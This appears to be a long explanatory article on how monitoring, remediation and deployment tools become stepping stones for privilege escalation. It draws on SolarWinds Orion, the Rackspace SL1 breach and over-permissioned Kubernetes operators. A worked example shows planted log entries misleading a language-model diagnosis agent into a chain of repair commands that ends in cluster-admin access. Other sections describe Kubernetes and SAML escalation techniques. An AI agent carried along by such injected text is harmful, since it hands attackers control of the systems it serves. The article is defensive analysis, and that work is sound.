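# Privilege Escalation Through AI Operations Tools: How Monitoring and Automated Repair Systems Become Stepping Stones

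## How one compromised operations tool leads to another

Organisations use operations tools to keep their computer systems running. Some gather measurements and raise an alarm when a service slows down or fails. Others make changes, such as restarting the service, undoing a faulty update or installing a new version, and a growing number use a language model to work out what went wrong and choose the repair. These tools need access to many other systems, so an intruder who takes over one can often move on to a more powerful one. In the best-known case, which investigators discovered in 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network monitoring product, and used it to enter the networks of Orion's customers.

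"AI operations" can mean AI that runs IT systems, which the industry shortens to AIOps. It can also mean the tools that run AI systems, including the software that trains models, serves them to users and holds the keys to paid model services. Both kinds of tool hold credentials that an attacker would want. With the first kind, the attacker may be able to deceive a language model into carrying out the next step of the attack, whereas the second kind may be ordinary software in which no model makes decisions.

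### What the tools do, and why they need access

Monitoring relies on telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and request traces that a system produces about its own operation. A monitoring agent is a program that runs on a machine, or on a cluster of machines that work as one, and sends this telemetry to a central server, where staff view it on dashboards. The term predates AI agents, and a monitoring agent need not involve AI. Monitoring tools need broad read access. To explain why payments are failing, for example, a tool has to see the payment service, the database behind it and the network between them. The logs it collects may contain passwords that programmers logged by accident. Many central servers also hold login details for the machines they monitor.

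An AIOps agent uses a language model to read telemetry, diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a typical incident in which a service becomes too slow after a routine update. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns the service, runs a few queries on logs, metrics and traces, and proposes a fix, perhaps switching off the new feature or sending traffic elsewhere. The fix must pass policy checks. It is then applied to a small share of the system first and rolled back automatically if things get worse. Even in this orderly example, the agent interacts with monitoring servers, log storage, the configuration repository, the ticketing system and the pipeline that installs software.

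Remediation, the change that repairs the fault, needs different permissions. Restarting a program requires the right to stop it, rolling back an update requires the right to replace software that customers are using, and changing a configuration requires the right to write a new one. Because nobody knows in advance which service will break, operators are tempted to give the repair tool rights over all of them.

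Deployment pipelines are older and even more powerful. A pipeline builds code, tests it and installs it on the live machines, for which it usually needs passwords and keys. Organisations tend to keep these in a secret store, a protected database of credentials, and give the pipeline a credential for the store.

Each of these tools logs in with a service account, an identity for software with its own credentials and permissions. Service accounts are active around the clock, so a login at an odd hour raises little suspicion.

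Bilal and colleagues describe the authority of an AIOps agent with three sets: the tools it may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the checks it cannot bypass. An agent with more autonomy has more write tools and should face more checks. They found fairly good evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations or run repairs in a closed loop.

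### Privilege, and who is borrowing it

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions one was not supposed to have. Lateral movement means going from one machine or account to another, whether or not the new one has more permissions. With operations tools, the two tend to happen together. For example, an intruder who moves from a log server to a repair tool also gains the repair tool's extra permissions.

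The classic remedy is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, but they added that the rule also leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. Organisations now mostly apply it through role-based access control (RBAC), which assigns permissions to roles and roles to identities.

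A second principle in the same paper gets less attention. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to minimize the mechanisms that many users share and all of them depend on, because each one is a potential path between its users. This principle fits central monitoring servers well, since they are very widely shared.

Least privilege limits what a program may do but doesn't settle on whose behalf it acts, a problem Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers using Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system directory so that it could record statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the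 billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The mistake is hard to identify. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy explains that the compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them, and that a list of forbidden names would have required updating the compiler whenever a sensitive file appeared. He concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which one to use. A program is called a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority.

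Ambient authority made the trick possible. A program has ambient authority when it need only name an object and an operation, and the system then checks whether the program's identity permits it. The system does not check where the name came from. Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may use a particular object. The customer then gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, so a customer without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write output there.

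Service accounts mostly work on ambient authority. A repair tool makes every request with the full rights of its account, and the receiving system cannot determine whether an engineer, another program or a line in a log file prompted the request. Researchers have misled AIOps agents with false log entries. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone tries to change what a language model does by planting text in the data it reads.

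### Identities as a graph

Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that a list of permissions is not enough to determine who can get access to what, because one permission can lead to another. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

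So draw every identity in an organisation, human or software, as a node. An arrow runs from u to v if whoever controls u can do at least one of the following:

- obtain v's password, key or token (a credential link);
- give v orders that v will carry out (a command link);
- write data on which v will act (a data link).

The blast radius of u, written R(u), is the set of other nodes reachable from u by following arrows. There is privilege escalation from u if some node in R(u) has a permission that u lacks. Each arrow represents a trust relation that somebody set up, usually for a good reason. An effective defence removes an arrow or makes it harder to follow.

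Security researchers have used graphs of this kind, called attack graphs, for decades. The closest forerunner is *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), from Microsoft. It graphed one large organisation with 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, using logins from eight and a half days in March 2007. Arrows in the graph showed control: a machine controls the account of anyone logged in to it, because it holds a ticket that lets it act for that person, and an account controls any machine on which it has administrator rights. From 981 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, an attacker could have reached more than 1,000 others. An algorithm then proposed arrows to remove, and an administrator judged which removals people would accept. After ten rounds, the number of machines that gave an attacker this reach had fallen from 981 to 41. These figures were calculated from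 the graph and nobody tested them by attacking the organisation, but the drop is large enough to be persuasive.

Automation was one of the habits that Dunagan and colleagues found dangerous. The easiest way to run a maintenance script on thousands of machines is to log in to each with one account that has administrator rights on all of them. An attacker who compromises any one of these machines can then take over the account and use it to access the rest. The researchers found that they could stop one such script from exposing the account by adding fewer than 20 lines of code.

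Heat-ray's arrows cover the first two kinds of link. Data links, the third kind, matter more now that language models read the data, but they give an attacker less control. Someone who has your password can do anything you can, while someone who can only write a line in a log you will read has some influence over you but no guarantee of the result. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) keeps two separate graphs. One records who has delegated authority to whom, the other records where each piece of information came from, and a system should consult both when an agent calls a tool. A single graph with labelled arrows is simpler and is enough to find the paths, but R(u) is a worst case wherever a path includes a data link.

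### A worked example

An imaginary small company has seven identities: a dashboard user, a log collector, a diagnosis agent, a remediation agent, a deployment pipeline, a secret store and a cluster administrator. A reasonable engineer might approve each of the seven connections between them.

| From | To | Kind of link | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard user | Diagnosis agent | Command | The user may ask the agent to look into a fault |
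| Log collector | Diagnosis agent | Data | The agent reads the logs that the collector delivers |
| Diagnosis agent | Remediation agent | Command | The diagnosis agent may order a repair |
| Remediation agent | Deployment pipeline | Command | Some repairs are rollbacks, which the pipeline performs |
| Deployment pipeline | Log collector | Command | The pipeline installs and configures the collector |
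| Deployment pipeline | Secret store | Credential | The pipeline has a token that opens the whole store |
| Secret store | Cluster administrator | Credential | The store contains the administrator's key |

(The administrator's own arrows are missing, since an attacker who has got that far has no higher to climb.)

The dashboard user is allowed to look at charts and ask questions. From this user, the arrows lead to the diagnosis agent, then the remediation agent, then the deployment pipeline. The pipeline has arrows to the log collector and the secret store, and the secret store has one to the cluster administrator. R(dashboard user) therefore contains all six other identities, so a user with almost no permissions of their own can gain control of the cluster.

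If we remove the arrow from the diagnosis agent to the remediation agent, the diagnosis agent can still report its diagnosis but can no longer order a repair. The same walk now stops after one step, so R(dashboard user) contains only the diagnosis agent. The result depends on which arrow we remove and where the walk starts.

| Arrow removed | Reachable from dashboard user | Reachable from log collector | Reachable from deployment pipeline |
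|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Log collector to diagnosis agent | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Diagnosis agent to remediation agent | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Deployment pipeline to secret store | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Cutting off the log collector greatly limits an attacker who starts there but has no effect on one who has stolen a dashboard login. Separating diagnosis from remediation works against both, but an attacker who starts in the pipeline, say through a poisoned software update, can still reach the administrator. Dividing systems so that access to one part gives no access to the others is called segmentation, and where to put the division depends on where one expects the attacker to come in. The counts also don't reflect that some nodes are more valuable than others. Even with the secret store out of reach, a dashboard user can still get to the pipeline, and whoever controls the pipeline can install software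 on the live machines.

An indirect path may replace a removed arrow. If a human engineer now reads the diagnosis and orders the repair, the engineer becomes an eighth node in the graph, with a data link from the diagnosis agent and a command link to the remediation agent. How much safety this adds depends on how carefully the engineer reads the diagnosis.

The example also shows a limit of least privilege. Restricting the diagnosis agent to the bare minimum, reading logs and requesting repairs, would not change its blast radius, because a compromise spreads through those repair requests. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues more generally that least privilege remains necessary but does not describe the exposure that arises when permissions are spread across several interacting agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes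 a related pattern, semantic privilege escalation, in which an agent makes a series of properly authorised tool calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone intended to allow. The attacker needs no software flaw, and checking permissions one call at a time will not detect the problem.

Heat-ray also provides some evidence that the arrows that matter most are not always attached to the accounts that look most powerful. Dunagan and colleagues compared their algorithm with rules of thumb applied to one account or group at a time. Taking administrator rights away from the security groups with the widest combination of members and machines left 503 of 1,000 starting points able to reach over 1,000 machines. Restricting powerful accounts to a single machine each left 776, and doing both left 240. The algorithm, which uses the paths through the whole graph, left 41.

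### How likely is the whole chain?

A graph of this kind shows what an attacker could do, but not how likely it is. Singhal and Ou (2011) tried to address this in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* by giving each step a probability. In one of their examples, an attacker must break into a web server, with probability 0.2, and from there into a database, with probability 0.6. The chance of reaching the database is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

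The same sum for the imaginary company might go as follows. An attacker controls the log collector. Say the chance of misleading the diagnosis agent through the logs is 0.9, the chance that the misled agent then gets the remediation agent to act is 0.5, and the chance of getting from there into the deployment pipeline is 0.3. If the three links are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

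0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135.

These numbers are illustrative. They make the chain look fairly safe, and Singhal and Ou naturally conclude that a longer path means lower risk.

That conclusion holds only if each step presents a new obstacle. Suppose the remediation agent and the pipeline run under the same service account. The 0.3 was an estimate for an attacker who controls the remediation agent and still has to find a way into the pipeline. With a shared credential, controlling the agent already gives the attacker access to the pipeline, so the third factor becomes 1 and the chain succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, more than three times the earlier figure. The correct rule is to multiply by the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have succeeded, and a shared credential can raise that probability to 1.

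Shared elements cause the opposite error when an attacker has several alternative routes, making the risk look higher than it is. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a first step that succeeds half the time, followed by a choice of five second steps that each succeed half the time. The true chance of getting through is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 0.48. Treating the five routes as independent, even though they share the first step, gives 0.76. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) has a starker example, with fifteen flaws in one software component, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. The chance that at least one is exploited is 26% if the flaws are treated as independent, but about 2% if they are treated as a single unit. The error in the chain seems to me the worse of the two, because it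 makes the risk look lower than it is.

I would not rely much on any of the individual probabilities. Singhal and Ou derived theirs from a three-level rating of how complicated an attack is, and Homer and colleagues concede that the true values are "virtually impossible to obtain". Many links between operations tools also present no obstacle, because a command link is a permission that its owners built to work every time. If the diagnosis agent may order any repair and the remediation agent may start any rollback, the second and third factors are both close to 1, and the attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on misleading the first agent. Even at 0.3 per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores a planted log entry once will probably ignore the same entry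 again, and a burst of strange entries may attract notice. But log entries take little effort to write, and an attacker can vary them.

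## Network monitoring servers: SolarWinds Orion and Rackspace

Attackers broke into networks through monitoring servers well before anyone connected language models to those servers. In 2020, intruders went from SolarWinds Orion servers to their victims' identity systems and on to cloud email. In 2024, an unidentified attacker broke into monitoring servers at Rackspace, a hosting company, and took customer data and some encrypted credentials, but apparently got no further. The published evidence only partly supports crediting Rackspace's defences for the difference.

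### What Orion held

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion as a suite for monitoring and managing networks. The Orion server polls routers, switches and other machines, meaning it contacts them at regular intervals to check their status. Many of these machines respond only if the server supplies a credential. SolarWinds' developer page *Credential Management* explains that polling and the discovery of new devices both use credentials stored in Orion. Some are simple shared passwords for SNMP, a common protocol for querying network equipment.

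A monitoring server has to present these passwords to other machines, so it needs either the passwords themselves or encrypted copies and a way to decrypt them. A website, by contrast, only has to check what its users type, so it can store their passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse. An attacker with full control of the monitoring server can often decrypt its encrypted passwords too. Each stored login is therefore a potential credential link from the server to the machine that accepts it.

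Administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges", well beyond device logins, so that it could see all the systems it monitored, according to the main alert on the attack from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020). Orion typically used many highly privileged accounts, and an intruder on the server could gain power over any system that trusted them. Orion could also send commands to network devices to manage their configuration, so CISA advised owners to check the settings and firmware of any device that an affected server managed and that showed signs of intrusion. Engineers have since given similarly broad privileges to monitoring software in Kubernetes clusters.

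### A signed update with a backdoor

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, dates the first break-in at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019, according to the company's chief executive. The intruders first inserted harmless test code into Orion, then from February 2020 inserted malicious code into a file that SolarWinds shipped in its regular updates. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

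SolarWinds signed the altered file with its own certificate, so the file passed the check that customers' machines make before installing an update. A signature proves that a file came from the vendor and hasn't changed since it was signed, but it doesn't protect against changes made before signing. In the graph's terms, every customer had given SolarWinds a command link to the customer's Orion server, and the intruders took over the sending end. Attackers who compromise build tools, as in the later Trivy and LiteLLM case, exploit the same kind of trust.

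Once installed, the code looked up an internet address specific to the victim. The reply could direct it to a second address, where the intruders could give it instructions. This let them choose which victims to pursue, and on most servers the backdoor did little more than report its presence. It sent messages at unpredictable intervals and imitated SolarWinds' own traffic. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and traced it to Orion.

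The intruders attacked far fewer customers than received the backdoor. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* gives SolarWinds' estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, and adds that the intruders pursued a smaller group of high-value targets, mainly for espionage. GAO's 2022 report says only that nearly 18,000 "could have received" it. According to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*, the 2022 report also cites a National Security Council official's count of nine compromised federal agencies and SolarWinds' estimate that fewer than 100 customers were actually hacked, which is at most about one in 180 recipients.

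These figures do not cover the whole espionage campaign. CISA also investigated victims who did not use Orion, or whose Orion servers showed no sign of exploitation. In some of these cases the intruders had guessed passwords or found poorly secured administrator credentials.

### From the server to forged sign-in tokens

An Orion server was on the victim's internal network, but the email the intruders wanted was often in Microsoft's cloud. The intruders used the identity system to get from one to the other.

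Many organisations let staff sign in once to use several cloud services. The organisation's sign-in server checks the password and issues a token, a short statement of who the user is, signed with a private key. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is a common format for these tokens. The cloud service verifies the signature and admits the user named in the token, normally without confirming with the sign-in server that it issued the token. Anyone who has the private key can therefore create a valid token for any user without knowing that user's password or passing a second check, such as a code sent to a phone.

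CISA's alert describes the chain in outline:

1. The intruders gained high privileges in Active Directory, the Microsoft software that holds the accounts of a Windows network and controls what they may do.
2. They used those privileges to obtain the SAML signing certificate and its key.
3. They forged tokens and presented them to the services that trusted the certificate, including hosted email.

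Each step relies on a credential, and the second gives the attacker much wider access, because whoever holds the key can access every account in every service that accepts its signature.

The least documented part of the attack is how the intruders got from the Orion server to high privileges in Active Directory. Orion's own privileged accounts are an obvious route. CISA also ordered agencies to defend against "kerberoasting", in which someone with an ordinary account requests a ticket encrypted with a service account's password and then tries to guess the password offline. The alert does not establish which route the intruders took at any given victim, so it is uncertain how often they depended on credentials from the Orion server.

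After reaching Microsoft's cloud, the intruders made sure they could return. They added their own credentials to existing service accounts, which let them read data through an official programming interface and left little trace. Microsoft also reported that they had set up new trust relationships for sign-in, and CISA believed they had done so in a case it handled. Replacing the stolen key would not have removed either kind of access.

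Forged tokens are hard to spot because the service accepts them as genuine. CISA suggested looking for tokens valid for 24 hours at an organisation where one hour was normal, or tokens with no record of the second sign-in check. The most useful test is probably to compare the cloud service's log with the sign-in server's, since a forged token appears in the first without a matching login in the second. Some Microsoft 365 licences, though, did not log all the relevant access. The intruders also targeted the mailboxes of IT and incident response staff, so CISA told victims to plan the clean-up through other channels.

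### CISA's instructions

On 13 December 2020, CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*, ordering civilian federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected Orion servers immediately and confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. Agencies with the necessary expertise first had to copy the servers' memory or disks as evidence. After removing the intruders' accounts and backdoors, agencies had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild it from trusted sources and reset every credential that Orion used or stored.

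The order to rebuild every monitored machine amounted to assuming that the intruders had reached all of Orion's neighbours in the graph. By 6 January 2021, CISA had replaced it with rules that depended on the evidence. An agency could rebuild Orion after a forensic investigation if its server had at most made the first automatic contact, but it had to keep the server disconnected and consult CISA if there were signs of further activity. For this purpose, CISA treated all machines that shared a trust relationship or any account credentials with Orion as one network, which is close to mapping Orion's credential links in the graph.

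The January rules also set conditions for using Orion again. Several of them remove arrows from the graph:

- Orion may not communicate with anything outside a separate network for device management, and certainly not with the public internet.
- An Orion server on the agency's premises may not hold any cloud accounts, and an Orion server in a cloud may monitor only that cloud.
- Before rebuilding an affected server, the agency must change every credential that the server has ever used. Service accounts should have the minimum privileges they need wherever possible.
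- Other systems' logs and Orion's own logs go to a separate store, which keeps them for at least 180 days.

The ban on cloud accounts removes a direct path from Orion to the cloud, but it would not have stopped the forged-token attack, which went through Active Directory. Preventing that attack would have required taking away Orion's powerful accounts on the internal network, or at least making their passwords hard to obtain.

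CISA was also wary of the repaired version of Orion. The US National Security Agency had verified that it no longer contained the known malicious code, but the intruders had spent a long time inside SolarWinds and probably knew Orion well enough to find other flaws. Where intruders had abused SAML, CISA's alert advised treating the whole identity system as compromised and rebuilding it. In April 2021, CISA gave the worst-affected agencies until 16 July to complete detailed steps for evicting the intruders.

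CISA closed the Orion directive in January 2026 along with nine others, according to The Record's *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives thanks to evolution of exploited vulnerabilities catalog*. In its announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*, CISA said the directive had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete.

### Rackspace, September 2024

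Rackspace used ScienceLogic's monitoring product, SL1, to watch some of its services and to offer customers an optional dashboard. On 24 September 2024, Rackspace discovered that someone had exploited a flaw in a third-party utility that ScienceLogic bundled with SL1. The flaw allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on the server over the network. It was a zero-day, so no patch existed when the attacker used it.

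ScienceLogic confirmed one case of exploitation in its customer notice, *Security Vulnerability Incident* (SaraLeslie, 2024). The flaw affected the central SL1 machines, including the database and administration servers, but not the collectors, which gather data from devices. ScienceLogic patched the systems it hosted and urged everyone else to install the update. It refused to name the bundled utility because other products might contain it and the name could help attackers. The flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, *CVE-2024-9537* (NIST, 2024), still called the component "unspecified" when NIST last modified it in June 2026. CISA's severity rating in that entry indicates that an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 21 October 2024 and gave federal agencies three weeks to apply the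 fix or stop using the product.

The attacker reached three internal monitoring web servers, according to a Rackspace statement quoted in *Rackspace monitoring data stolen in ScienceLogic zero-day attack* (Toulas, 2024). The stolen data included customers' account names and numbers, usernames, and device names and IP addresses. It also included Rackspace's "internal device agent credentials", encrypted with AES-256. Rackspace replaced these credentials as a precaution and switched off the monitoring graphs on its customer portal until it could install the fix. Its forensic investigation found no access to customers' configurations or hosted data.

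It isn't clear whether the attackers moved between machines. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Day Breach at Rackspace Sparks Vendor Blame Game* reported that they appeared to "pivot" from ScienceLogic's software to the web servers. But Rackspace attributed the access to the exploit itself and said it used the affected system for internal performance reports. This fits better with the three servers being the ones that ran SL1, in which case there was no lateral movement.

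### Was it the encryption?

AES-256 has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible keys, which is too many for anyone to have guessed the right one, so the protection depended on where Rackspace kept the key. If it was on the same servers, an attacker who could run programs there might have been able to find it or make the software decrypt the credentials. The stolen copies were useless if only some other machine could use the key. In its statement, Rackspace didn't say where the key was kept or which systems the credentials would have given access to.

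SL1 can hold valuable logins. ScienceLogic's *Managing Credentials* lists credential types for databases, user directories and remote control of machines. ScienceLogic also documents how to connect SL1 to CyberArk, an external credential service, through software installed on each collector. This setup can keep passwords out of the central database, but an attacker who takes over a collector may still be able to request them. Whether Rackspace used this setup is not public.

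Once Rackspace replaced the stolen credentials, the old ones no longer worked, even if the attacker later decrypted them. Replacing them couldn't undo anything that happened between the theft and the change, however, and Rackspace gave the date it discovered the flaw but not the date of the break-in.

| Link | SolarWinds Orion | Rackspace |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker to monitoring server | Update signed by the vendor | Zero-day flaw in a bundled utility |
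| What the server could reach | Often much of the network, through privileged accounts | Not public; Rackspace describes a system for internal reports |
| What the server stored | Logins for the systems it monitored | Customer and device details, encrypted device agent credentials |
| Server to a stronger identity | High privileges in Active Directory, then the signing key | None found |
| Furthest known access | Cloud email and other services that trusted the key | Three monitoring web servers |
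| Treatment of credentials | CISA ordered agencies to reset all that Orion used or stored | Rackspace replaced the device agent credentials |

The attack chain at Rackspace was most plausibly short because the server had a limited role. A system that only produces performance reports needs few rights over other machines, and if Rackspace had separated it from customers' systems, the attacker would have had few opportunities to escalate. But this explanation relies on the company's own description after the attack, and there is no published account of the server's permissions or network connections. Alternatively, the attacker may have wanted only the data, or Rackspace may have interrupted the attack before it could go further.

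Well over 99% of the customers who received the Orion backdoor suffered no known follow-up through it. The intruders chose other targets, so this figure isn't evidence that nearly all of those customers had excellent defences. An attack chain that stops early is weak evidence that a control stopped it unless investigators can point to a failed attempt, and neither Rackspace nor ScienceLogic has described one.

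Blocking Orion servers from connecting to outside addresses, as CISA later required, would probably have stopped the Orion chain. The backdoor needed instructions from the internet, so the intruders could not have used it to control a blocked server, even if the first lookup had got out through the organisation's own name server. This form of segmentation requires no knowledge of the malicious code and works even when the update carries a valid signature.

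Installing patches promptly would not have prevented either break-in. Rackspace had no patch to install, and the Orion update itself contained the malicious code. CISA still required agencies that kept Orion to install new versions within 48 hours of release. The rule is sensible because the intruders probably knew the code well, but it also preserves the update channel that lets SolarWinds run code on every Orion server.

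## Monitoring and automation software with too many permissions in Kubernetes

Orion was powerful because administrators gave it privileged accounts. In Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running software across many machines, a monitoring tool usually comes with a list of permissions chosen by its vendor, and customers who follow the installation instructions grant all of them. A vendor that requests too many permissions therefore weakens every cluster where the tool runs. Vendors have begun to treat excessive permissions as a security flaw in themselves. In 2026, IBM and Red Hat both fixed products whose permissions could have let an attacker take over a whole cluster.

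### How Kubernetes divides up access

In a Kubernetes cluster, each machine is a node. Software runs on the nodes in pods, each of which holds one or more programs that share storage and a network connection. Administrators divide the cluster into namespaces, perhaps one for each team or customer. They keep passwords, keys and tokens in objects called secrets. Each pod and secret belongs to one namespace.

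Each pod runs under a service account. When a program in the pod wants to read or change something in the cluster, it sends the account's token with its request, and Kubernetes checks the account's permissions. A permission pairs an action with a kind of object, as in "list secrets" or "create pods". Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* defines four kinds of object that administrators use to assign permissions. Roles and ClusterRoles are lists of permissions, and RoleBindings and ClusterRoleBindings attach those lists to users or service accounts. A RoleBinding applies in one namespace and a ClusterRoleBinding in the whole cluster, so a backup tool that gets permission to read secrets through a ClusterRoleBinding can read the passwords stored in every namespace.

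In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that does an administrator's routine work. Kubernetes' *Operator pattern* describes operators as a way to put into code what the person looking after a service knows about deploying it and handling its faults. For example, a user who wants a database writes a short request, called a custom resource, specifying the number of copies and the amount of storage. The operator watches for these requests, sets up the database and keeps it running. Anyone who can write such a request can therefore instruct the operator. Since one operator often serves many namespaces, it tends to hold permissions in all of them.

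### Permissions that amount to full control

The standard role cluster-admin permits everything. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that several seemingly much weaker permissions can lead to cluster-admin access.

The simplest case is an account that can read secrets in every namespace. An account that may only "list" secrets can read them too, because the reply to a list request includes their contents. If one secret is an administrator's token, whoever controls the account can log in as the administrator. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Take Over the Whole Cluster* that not every cluster stores such a token. Even without one, the secrets may include keys to databases and cloud accounts outside the cluster.

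Kubernetes normally stops an account from granting rights it doesn't have, but two permissions lift this restriction. "Escalate" lets an account add rights it lacks to a role, and "bind" lets it assign a role that includes such rights. An account that can create ClusterRoleBindings and also has "bind" can make itself a cluster administrator in one step.

Someone who can run commands in any pod can pick one with a powerful service account and use that account's token. Permission to create pods is about as strong, since a new pod can run under any service account in its namespace and read the secrets there. The Kubernetes project also warns about the nodes/proxy permission. An account with only "get" access to it appears read-only but can run commands in every pod on a node, and these commands bypass the audit log.

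Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with KubeVirt, which manages virtual machines inside a cluster. KubeVirt ran a "handler" on every node, and each handler could change the settings of every other node. KubeVirt also had an operator that ran on just one node and could list every secret. An attacker who controlled any node could use its handler to mark all other nodes as unfit to run pods. Kubernetes would then move the operator to the attacker's node, where the attacker could take its token and read the secrets. KubeVirt's developers responded by restricting the operator to the secrets it needs. However, the handler could still change other nodes, so an attacker could use it to pull in a privileged pod from another product.

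### The flaws at IBM and Red Hat

IBM's Turbonomic analyses how applications use computing resources and plans how to use them better. Its Prometurbo agent collects measurements for it from Prometheus, a popular monitoring system. In April 2026, IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) disclosed that the agent had excessive permissions throughout the cluster, including read access to every secret. An attacker who compromised the agent's operator or service account could steal credentials and potentially take over the cluster. The flaw, CVE-2026-6389, affects versions 8.16.0 to 8.17.6, according to both the bulletin and NVD's *CVE-2026-6389 Detail* (2026). IBM rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, offered no workaround, and told customers to reinstall the agent at version 8.18.0.

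Instana, another IBM monitoring product, had a flaw that an attacker could exploit without compromising its operator. The operator sets up monitoring agents for users who request them and gives each agent a ClusterRoleBinding. It named this binding after the user's request and left out the namespace. Agent names need only be unique within a namespace, so two customers on the same cluster can each call their agent "production". ClusterRoleBindings belong to the whole cluster, so both requests then referred to the same binding. By giving an agent the same name as another customer's, an attacker could make the operator overwrite or delete that customer's binding, which cut off the victim's monitoring.

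IBM's *Security Bulletin* of 2 September 2026 gives this flaw, CVE-2026-19274, a severity of 9.6. The score reflects serious damage to integrity and availability but no loss of confidentiality, which suggests that IBM was more worried about sabotage than about an attacker reading data with the hijacked permissions. A related flaw, CVE-2026-19283, did expose data. The operator copied login credentials for etcd, the database in which Kubernetes stores the cluster's state, without checking the destination namespace, so a user could direct them to a namespace that the user controlled. Both flaws affect builds 1.0.303 to 1.0.323 of the Instana agent, and IBM fixed them in build 1.0.324.

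Red Hat's case concerns OpenShift AI, a platform for building and running AI models. One of its operators sets up data-science pipelines, which are sequences of automated steps such as preparing data and training a model. The bug report, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18608 data-science-pipelines-operator* (2026), compares the operator's permissions with what it needs:

| Permission in every namespace | What the operator needs |
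|---|---|
| Any action on pods, including running commands in them | Neither; it never runs commands in pods |
| Creating, changing and deleting ClusterRoles and ClusterRoleBindings | Only roles and bindings that apply within a namespace |
| Any action on any object belonging to Kubeflow, a machine learning toolkit | Only the objects that define its own pipelines |
| Deployments and services of every type | Only the standard types |

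The permission to run commands came from the upstream Kubeflow project, where the workflow controller uses it. Somebody had also granted it to the operator across the whole cluster.

Red Hat concluded that anyone who compromised the operator's pod would effectively become a cluster administrator. Gaining that access through role bindings looks less certain than the report implies. The listed permissions on roles and bindings do not include "bind" or "escalate", so Kubernetes should refuse to attach a role stronger than the operator's own. But an attacker could still use the operator to start a pod under any service account or run commands in a pod that already had a powerful one.

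MITRE's register entry, *Data-science-pipelines-operator* (2026), lists OpenShift AI 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4 as affected by the flaw. Red Hat received the report on 3 August 2026 and published it a week later, with corrected builds for all three versions. Red Hat also found much the same pattern in the platform's dashboard and rated that flaw critical. Its *CVE-2026-18949* describes a dashboard service account that could read and delete secrets across the cluster and create ClusterRoleBindings.

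### How common is the problem?

Any estimate depends on what the attacker controls at the start. Yang and colleagues assumed control of one node. In *EPScan*, Gu, Tan and colleagues (2025) assumed control of one pod because they thought a node was hard to take over in practice. In *Breaking the Bulkhead*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) assumed only legitimate access to a single namespace, which any customer of a shared cluster would have.

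| Study | Attacker starts with | Sample | Potentially vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One node | 153 open-source projects | 51 (33%) |
| Gu and colleagues | One pod | 108 open-source applications | 50 (46%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Access to one namespace | 2,268 operators from GitHub | 318 (14%) |

These percentages measure different things. Yang and colleagues looked for ways to become cluster administrator. They installed each project, used a script to flag dangerous permissions, and then carried out attacks by hand, which took about three hours per application. Of the 51 projects, 40 provided only part of an attack, which also required another vulnerable product in the same cluster. The other 11, or 7% of the sample, were sufficient on their own. Thirty-two projects had replied by publication and all confirmed the reports, but only ten had fixed the problem.

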